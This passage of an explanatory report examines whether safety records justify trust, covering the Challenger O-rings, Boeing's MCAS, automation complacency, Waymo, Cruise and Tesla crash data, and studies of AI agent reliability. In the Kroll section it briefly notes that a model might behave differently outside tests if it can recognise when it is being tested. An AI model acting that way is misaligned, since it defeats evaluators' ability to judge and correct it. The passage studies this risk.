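4. They and their managers formally accept the risk.
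5. The Shuttle flies again and returns, which seems to show that they were right.

When slightly worse damage appears, people compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design. Each decision is a small step from the previous one, so nobody has to approve the whole change at once. Vaughan thought that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly broken them. At the time, the warnings looked weak, mixed and routine.

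People can interpret the same damage as a safety margin or as a failure. On a space shuttle flight in January 1985, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in tests. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for. He argued that such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

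Engineers did not understand the erosion well enough to call the remaining two-thirds of the ring a safety margin. They would have needed to know what caused the erosion and what would stop it from going deeper. In April 1985, gas burned through the first ring in another type of joint and began to erode the second.

Seven safe returns were also weak statistical evidence of safety. If each flight with a damaged joint had a 35% chance of ending in disaster, all seven would still return safely about 5% of the time (0.65^7). So at the usual 95% confidence level, the record could rule out only risks above about 35% per flight.

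Forecasters expected a very cold night before *Challenger*'s last launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Much of the discussion had concerned flights with damaged joints, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The presidential commission later included the flights without damage and found that all four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damaged joints, compared with three of about twenty warmer launches. This comparison showed a link with cold that was not apparent from the damaged flights alone.

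In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to rate the manager of an uncrewed space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. The manager made the same decisions in all three cases, but participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

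Complex machines produce oddities all the time, and nobody could run them if every oddity stopped work. Only hindsight shows which warnings were serious. But engineers can write down before a test which results would make them stop. It is then much harder for them to move the limit without noticing once they see the damage.

Boeing also had warnings about MCAS. Its safety assessment assumed pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test, a pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned this test result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, apparently nobody told the FAA. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The next year, after MCAS had repeatedly worked against a test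 pilot, participants in a review meeting discussed false sensor readings and decided no redesign was necessary.

### People who stop checking

People often use an imperfect machine on the understanding that someone will catch its mistakes. This works less well as the mistakes become rarer, because people who supervise a machine that is usually right check it less than they should. Psychologists call this automation complacency.

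Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor an automatic system in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to correct any faults the system missed. For some volunteers, the system caught a constant share of the faults, either 56% or 88%. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Volunteers noticed about 82% of the missed faults when the system's reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did well in both conditions.

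These were volunteers in a laboratory, and the automatic system failed far more often than anyone would tolerate in an aircraft. Rarer failures are probably harder to catch, because the supervisor gets little practice, has other work to do, and has good reason to expect the machine to be right again.

A 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, measured the effect of rarity. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The first two columns below give their results, and the last works out how many tools they would miss in 1,000 images:

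| Share of images containing a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

Suppose a person reviewing a machine's work misses 16% of its errors when the machine is wrong 10% of the time, but 30% when it is wrong 1% of the time. If the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the errors that get past the reviewer fall from 16 to 3 per 1,000 outputs. The machine makes a tenth as many errors, but the system as a whole is only about five times safer. A manager who assumed that the reviewer would still miss 16% of errors would expect only 1.6 per 1,000 to get through, about half the actual number.

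The air traffic controllers in Procter and Rouncefield's study may have stayed alert partly because their tools were wrong so often. With a much better tool, they could find it harder to remember its weaknesses. One remedy is to plant errors, as airports do when they insert fake weapons into some X-ray images. This gives screeners practice and lets managers measure how many fakes the screeners miss.

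Kroll and colleagues point out that the human backup often takes the blame when the machine fails. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the woman.

### What these cases suggest about AI

Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs wrote *Unsafe at any AUC* to apply such lessons to AI. AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy, and the title alludes to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars. The paper identifies six mistakes that organisations keep making: they underestimate risks, reward the wrong things, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and pass responsibility to operators and users.

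In AI, Kroll and colleagues see people treating good scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of a model, as proof of safety. A benchmark score comes from a particular setting, so it may be a poor guide to how a model will perform in a different use, or how it will behave outside tests if it can recognise when it is being tested. Kroll and colleagues also describe companies that release new models quickly for fear of falling behind and rely on a "human in the loop" to catch mistakes.

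For example, American health providers chose patients for extra care using a model that judged how ill patients were by the cost of their past care. But providers spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers missed this even though they had worried about bias. Such a model can have an excellent record of predicting costs and still be poor at finding the sickest patients.

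Kroll and colleagues take their positive example from the software industry. Large online services use an approach called site reliability engineering, in which managers decide in advance how much downtime a service may have. If the service uses up this "error budget", they delay new features until it becomes more reliable. Senior managers can override the limit, but the practice is designed to discourage this. An agreed limit makes it harder to treat each new failure as normal. However, it usually protects something companies already want, such as keeping a website online. Kroll and colleagues think outside pressure, such as regulation, may be necessary when safety conflicts with a company's interests.

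The paper is better at identifying dangers than at showing how likely they are. It draws its lessons mostly from disasters, and many organisations that rush their work or suppress bad news may never have one. Some of its remedies are also untested. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that there is little research on whether documenting AI models and datasets makes anyone safer. But they are right to warn that a record without problems does not prove that nothing is wrong.

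### Did the repairs restore trust?

An optimist could reply that people learned from all of these failures and rebuilt the trust they had misplaced. Ariane 5 flew 117 times before it retired in 2023, with only one more complete loss. AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and added hardware safeguards against software errors. NASA redesigned the Shuttle's booster joints, and they never destroyed another Shuttle. Boeing changed MCAS to use two sensors, and the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

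A serious failure need not make a technology untrustworthy forever, but repairs differ in how much they fix. After a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed a patient in Hamilton, its manufacturer, AECL, changed a switch and told users that the machine was now safer. More overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing individual software faults did not make the machine safe, because there would always be another fault. The hardware safeguards that AECL later added were a better repair because they could also protect patients from faults that nobody had found. Hospitals and the US Food and Drug Administration had to push for these changes, and AECL revised its repair plan five times. Other manufacturers may not have applied the lesson. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still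 have.

Organisations can also repair a part without changing the habits that led to its failure. NASA had come to accept damaged O-rings before the loss of *Challenger*. Afterwards, it gradually came to accept foam strikes during launch in much the same way, until one destroyed *Columbia*. Downer expects Boeing to fix the MAX's missing-bolt problem, but worries about other decisions whose effects on safety take much longer to show.

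### Questions to ask about a record

By itself, a good record shows only that a particular version did its job in particular conditions, as far as anyone noticed. Before relying on it for anything more, people should ask:

- **What has changed?** This includes the machine, its software, its surroundings and its users, as well as any safeguards that somebody has removed.
- **Which parts prevented harm?** If a backup or a person caught some of the failures, the record belongs partly to them.
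- **Who counted the failures?** The answer is more convincing if those people had access to all the reports and nothing to lose by publishing them.
- **How many near misses were there, and could anyone explain them?** An unexplained near miss is evidence of danger even if nobody was hurt.
- **Did anyone set the limits before seeing the results?** If the limits moved later, somebody should be able to give a reason other than the lack of an accident.
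- **How well do the people checking the machine catch errors at its present error rate?** Planted errors can measure this.
- **Would an unsafe system have produced a worse record by now?** If it would probably have looked just as good, the record is not yet a reason to trust the machine.

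## What have driverless cars shown so far?

Driverless cars have shown that a machine that learned much of its task from examples can earn trust through its safety record. So far, outsiders can properly check that record for only one company, Waymo. On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they have not yet driven far enough to show whether the same is true of fatal crashes.

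The term "self-driving" is used for two kinds of car. A driverless car does all the driving within set limits, such as a particular city, and nobody aboard has to watch the road. A car with driver assistance, such as a Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, steers and brakes by itself, but a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over at any moment. If a car of the second kind has a good record, that record reflects the driver's performance as well as the software's.

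### Uber and Cruise

Companies developing driverless cars first tested them with safety drivers, employees who sat at the wheel to correct the software's mistakes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

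The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one, leaving the driver alone to do the kind of monitoring that volunteers in Parasuraman's experiments did badly.

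By 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was carrying passengers in San Francisco without safety drivers. That September it published a comparison in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions per mile than human ride-hail drivers. On 2 October a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. After stopping, it began to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet.

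California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology and had not told officials about the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out what happened after the first stop. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to a federal investigation, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

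*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) observes that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes involved. Neither crash is much evidence of the average risk of riding in that company's cars. But each gave outsiders reason to doubt the people behind the cars, and in Cruise's case to doubt their honesty, which collision rates don't measure. When regulators learn that a company has left out the worst part of one crash, they have less reason to believe its account of the others.

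### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo (2023) reported that in their first million driverless miles, its cars had two collisions that a human driver would normally have reported to the police. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts the latest number above 500,000.

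By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five metropolitan areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's online safety report compares their crashes with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
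| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Someone suffered a serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates correspond to about 183 injury crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If we treat the human rate as exact and account only for chance, the 95% interval is roughly 79% to 85% fewer crashes. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the interval is wider, from about 85% to 99% fewer, but even an 85% reduction is large.

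The difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and seven with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. This is probably because a careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has little control over the car behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

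Peer-reviewed papers by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, reached similar results with less data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes at 7.1 million miles. At 56.7 million miles, Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. The advantage has therefore lasted as the distance driven grew almost fortyfold.

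### How the human benchmark is built

Most of the argument about these figures concerns the human side of the comparison, because nobody records human driving as closely as Waymo records its own. The company builds its benchmark as follows:

1. It takes its own crashes from the reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It counts them whoever was at fault.
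2. It uses police records and traffic estimates to work out how often passenger vehicles crash in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It raises the human rate of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them never reach the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes.

Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or the vehicles in them, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in a crash. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

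The third step is open to dispute because the 32% is a national estimate and reporting habits differ between cities. But without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

An outside check shows that the fourth step makes a much bigger difference. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, read federal reports on 977 incidents between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Most were too minor. Over 50 million driverless miles, they counted 64 Waymo crashes serious enough to report, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

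In San Francisco, however, the institute found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds and 76% fewer injury crashes, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. The institute's benchmark for human drivers in the San Francisco area is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of it is probably because the institute averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive.

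Waymo's approach is better in principle, since a taxi that spends its day downtown should be compared with other cars downtown. But it makes the headline percentage depend on a model of where crashes happen. Waymo's cars still seem to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Their rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is about half of even the institute's human rate, which is much lower than the one Waymo used.

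In Austin, the institute found that Waymo's cars crashed 3% more often than people did, but this finding was based on two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

### What the comparison leaves out

Critics quoted by Infobae argue that a new car full of expensive sensors will naturally be safer than the average human-driven car, which may be old and have a distracted driver. They think the figures mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested part of this objection by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models, so having newer cars explains little of the difference.

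The average human driver is a low standard in another way, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. Teoh and colleagues think the average is a useful baseline, but warn that beating it does not by itself make a car "safe". Which baseline to use depends on what the car replaces. Someone who would otherwise have driven home drunk gains much more from a robotaxi than someone who would have taken a taxi with a cautious driver.

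Many of Waymo's cars travel empty between passengers, and about half of the 64 crashed cars in the institute's study had nobody inside. Because fewer people are aboard to be hurt, Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better than they otherwise would. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and Waymo has a similar advantage in the airbag figures.

The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and it cannot cover conditions the cars have not driven in. None of the five areas gets much snow. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

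Some of the credit belongs to Waymo's remote employees, who can advise a car when it meets something confusing. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, and so many cars requested help at once that the employees fell behind and stationary cars blocked streets. Nobody could have predicted this from one car's record. The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, but cars that share software and remote employees can fail together.

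Waymo also combines the results of every version of its software, so years of good driving could obscure a recent decline in safety. Comparing its last two reports provides a rough check. The March 2026 report covered 220.6 million miles. Judging by the totals, there were about 27 more injury crashes in the next 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million miles, down from 0.71, with no additional serious-injury crashes. Waymo may still revise the recent numbers, but they show no sign that the cars have become more dangerous as the company has grown.

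Waymo wrote most of the studies and has an obvious stake in the results. However, it publishes its mileage, its method and a list of its crashes that anyone can check against federal records. The insurers' institute reached a similar conclusion using a different method, but it still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. If a company overstated its miles by 10%, its crash rate would look about 9% lower than it was. An error of that size would not change the conclusion about Waymo, though it could easily change the conclusion about a company whose cars were only slightly safer than human drivers.

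### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

Waymo says that it has not driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, and it does not report them separately. The institute's data allow a rough estimate of how close Waymo is to driving enough. Human drivers in the institute's study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of city streets, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

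Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other cars died. In September 2025, according to the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove away. The total is very unlikely to exceed three, because Waymo's count of three serious-injury crashes includes any fatal ones.

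If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have had about a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes, and about a 15% chance of three or fewer. So the record suggests fewer deaths, but not at the usual 95% confidence level. The total distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if nobody dies.

The large fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence that driverless cars also cause fewer deaths, since a car that rarely injures anyone badly is unlikely to kill anyone. It would be a poor guide only if driverless cars killed people in ways that seldom cause lesser injuries, such as a faulty update that sent many cars through red lights on the same afternoon. Nothing like this has happened, but the miles driven so far are weak evidence that it won't, because they were all driven before the next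 update.

### Tesla

Tesla's cars with driver assistance have driven far more miles than Waymo's, but their record is much harder to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's blog post, cites Tesla's claim that cars using its software have a ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. It also counts 950 crashes in the first nine months of 2026 that involved Tesla's driver assistance and inflated an airbag, far more than a year earlier. Both could be true, since many more people now use the software. But a human was supposed to be supervising the cars, so neither number shows how safely they would drive alone.

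Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee aboard who could intervene. Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that the robotaxis had nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, compared with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. It uses the human rate per crash instead of per vehicle, and Tesla's nine crashes included some that few people would report to the police. In the institute's study, only 22% of incidents with driverless cars and their test vehicles were serious enough to report. If that held for Tesla, it had about two such crashes, or four per million miles, the same as the human rate. But the government had raised its reporting threshold shortly before the service began, so Tesla's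 share was probably higher. If all nine would have counted, the rate was 18 per million miles, more than four times the human rate. Tesla's robotaxis drove too few miles for a precise comparison, but they were probably no safer than ordinary drivers in those months, even with someone aboard to prevent crashes.

In September 2026 Tesla started a service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car it designed for driverless use. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, gives a total of eight crashes in the first two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles per hour or less, and the two that injured someone happened in faster tests with a driver aboard. Without the number of miles driven, we can't tell whether eight crashes is a good result.

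The two companies differ most in what they disclose:

| | Waymo's driverless cars | Tesla's robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Mileage | published by city, with regular updates | limited figures |
| Descriptions of crashes | mostly public in federal records | withheld at Tesla's request until 2026 |
| Remote staff | advise the car | can drive the car |
| Crash rate from the insurers' institute | 68% below human drivers | none, for lack of mileage data |

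When some of the withheld crash descriptions became public in May 2026, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that a remote employee had been driving in at least two of the crashes. One of them drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence. Anyone who had assumed that the software was in control whenever no passenger was driving would have wrongly counted these crashes against it. Records of Tesla's driver assistance are still partly redacted, so Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, could learn little about the three additional deaths they found in federal filings.

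When a company keeps its data private, the public has no record to base its trust on. The company may have commercial reasons for this, and its silence does not prove that its cars are dangerous.

### Recalls and investigations

Waymo has had to correct its cars several times. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because faulty software made them drive into chains, gates and other barriers. Later that year, Waymo issued another recall after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. In May 2026, it paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how the cars handle construction sites.

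Crash records can miss dangerous mistakes like the school bus violations. A car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody, so thousands of these mistakes could leave the injury statistics unchanged until a child stepped out. People can mistake such warnings for successes, as with the damaged O-rings on the Space Shuttle. In this case, school officials and regulators noticed the violations and pressed the company to act.

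In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. If this is accurate, an attentive human driver might have done worse. But a driver who knew children were arriving at school might already have been going more slowly, and it takes an investigator to judge which comparison is fair.

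NHTSA asked Tesla for information within weeks of the Austin launch, after videos showed its robotaxis braking erratically and driving on the wrong side of the road. Boilers and airliners improved through recalls and inquiries, so these are not necessarily evidence that a technology has failed. A company may have no recalls because nobody is looking for faults.

### Do people trust them?

In an early 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, only 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, and about 60% said they would be afraid to. Yet within two years passengers were taking more than half a million Waymo rides a week. These findings are compatible because the riders are a small, self-selected part of the population.

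The survey question also covers machines with very different records. A person who read about Cruise and answered "no" judged Cruise reasonably, but the same answer counts against Waymo. People can just as easily transfer trust from one system to another. Someone who has had ten uneventful rides in a Waymo may feel safer taking their eyes off the road in a Tesla that requires them to watch it.

The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' terrible record. His complaint is fair when it comes to injuries. But Infobae reports that officials in some large cities hesitate to admit Waymo because of blocked traffic and lost driving jobs, which a lower injury rate would not fix.

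### Trust in one system, city by city

The record justifies relying on Waymo's cars for ordinary trips on city streets in the areas where they have driven tens of millions of miles. It is weaker evidence about other places, where the software is much the same but the streets, weather and drivers differ. David Harkey, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

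Waymo expands in stages, according to its blog. It first drives in a new city with a specialist at the wheel, then without one but with employees as passengers. Next it admits people from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. In Houston, moving from the waiting list to anyone with the app took from February to August 2026, and more than 100,000 people rode during that time. Waymo is repeating the early stages with a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. This resembles the staged deployment that Bishop and colleagues recommend. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need roughly 16 months to double its total distance, which leaves time to notice any problems.

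But total distance is a poor measure of how many new conditions the cars have faced. A million miles in a Denver winter would add less than half a percent to Waymo's total, but would make up most of its driving on icy roads. Passengers in Phoenix can rely on a record of 92 million local miles, while the first passengers in Denver have to rely on the similarity between the two cities, the tests Waymo ran before accepting passengers, and the company's willingness to stop driving when it snows.

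## Are AI models becoming more reliable, or only more capable?

AI models are becoming more reliable, but more slowly than they are becoming capable. The best models can now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person several days, and recent models break fewer of the rules their users set. But a model still often succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next. The best-known measure of AI progress also does not cover success rates above 80%.

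Most of the evidence concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by using tools and software.

### What an average success rate hides

Suppose two agents handle refund requests for an airline, and each succeeds 90% of the time. The first always fails on the same tenth of requests, those involving two currencies. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any request. The airline can discover the first agent's weakness and send those requests to a person, but it can't do the same for the second because it can't tell in advance which requests will fail.

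The airline can tell the two agents apart only by repeating the test. If it gives each agent the same 100 requests five times, the first will get 90 of them right all five times. The second will get only about 59 right all five times, because 0.9^5 is about 0.59.

Real agents fall between the two. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports the results of OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

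Some developers now publish results for repeated attempts. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and said that it correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model's average success rate could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed on the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

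### The Princeton study

The most thorough study of whether agents are becoming more reliable is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customer service, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

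Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its work. They then scored four qualities, which they took from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

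- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when the wording, the data format or the tools change.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm this could do.

These four scores summarise twelve measurements. To measure the consistency of outcomes, the researchers take the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task, p, and calculate

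(2p − 1)².

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. The measure of robustness to wording is the agent's success rate on reworded instructions divided by its success rate on the originals. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

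The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Over 24 months of new models, overall reliability improved only a little, even though the models became much more accurate. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The qualities also improved at different rates:

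| Quality | Change in recent models |
|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes | little improvement, and still low in all models |
| Robustness to tool failures and changed formats | already high in most models |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Match between confidence and success rate | clear improvement |
| Ability to tell successes from failures | better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |
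| Obedience to rules on τ-bench | clear improvement |

The fourth and fifth rows are easy to confuse. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its success rate. But it reports the same confidence when it is wrong, so its users can't tell which answers to check.

The most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds. Serious violations were rare, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that even a few could do a lot of damage.

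The study has several limits, most of them stated in the paper. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 tasks is a small sample. The researchers tried only one way of connecting the models to tools on each benchmark. They used a language model, which can make mistakes, to judge whether agents had broken rules. Where they could, they turned off a setting that makes a model's output vary, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested. The study does not include GPT-6 Astra or its successors, and results for one model may not apply to the next.

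The formula for consistency has another weakness. Over many runs, an agent with a 10% chance of success on every task would score about 0.64, the same as an agent with a 90% chance. A model could therefore become far more useful without its consistency score changing. This may partly explain why smaller models often scored as well as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason, that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

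### Does capability bring reliability with it?

One objection to the study is that a capable enough model would also be reliable, because a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current models are far from perfect, and that developers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. As long as models make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two refund agents do.

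The objection is somewhat stronger than this reply suggests, because high accuracy forces consistency up well before accuracy reaches 100%. For a given average success rate a, the consistency score is lowest when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task. If the agent makes enough attempts, the score therefore can't fall below (2a − 1)², which is 0.25 for an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

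Capability and reliability are also hard to separate in long tasks. Suppose that a task has 100 steps, and that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If any error ruins the task, the agent completes it with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 ends in an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing the task rises to about 90%. An agent that is better at catching its own mistakes may therefore look much more capable. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR researchers (Kwa et al., 2025) attribute the growing length of the tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

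Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that an agent's errors can accumulate from step to step and that some of its actions are irreversible. An agent can rewrite a faulty program but may not be able to recover money it has sent to the wrong account.

As models become more capable, they also become somewhat more reliable on tasks that have become easy for them. But people tend to give a better model harder work, and it may fail at that work as often as the old model did on easier tasks.

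### How long a task can a model complete?

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success. A horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since the model is usually several times faster than a person.

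Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts.

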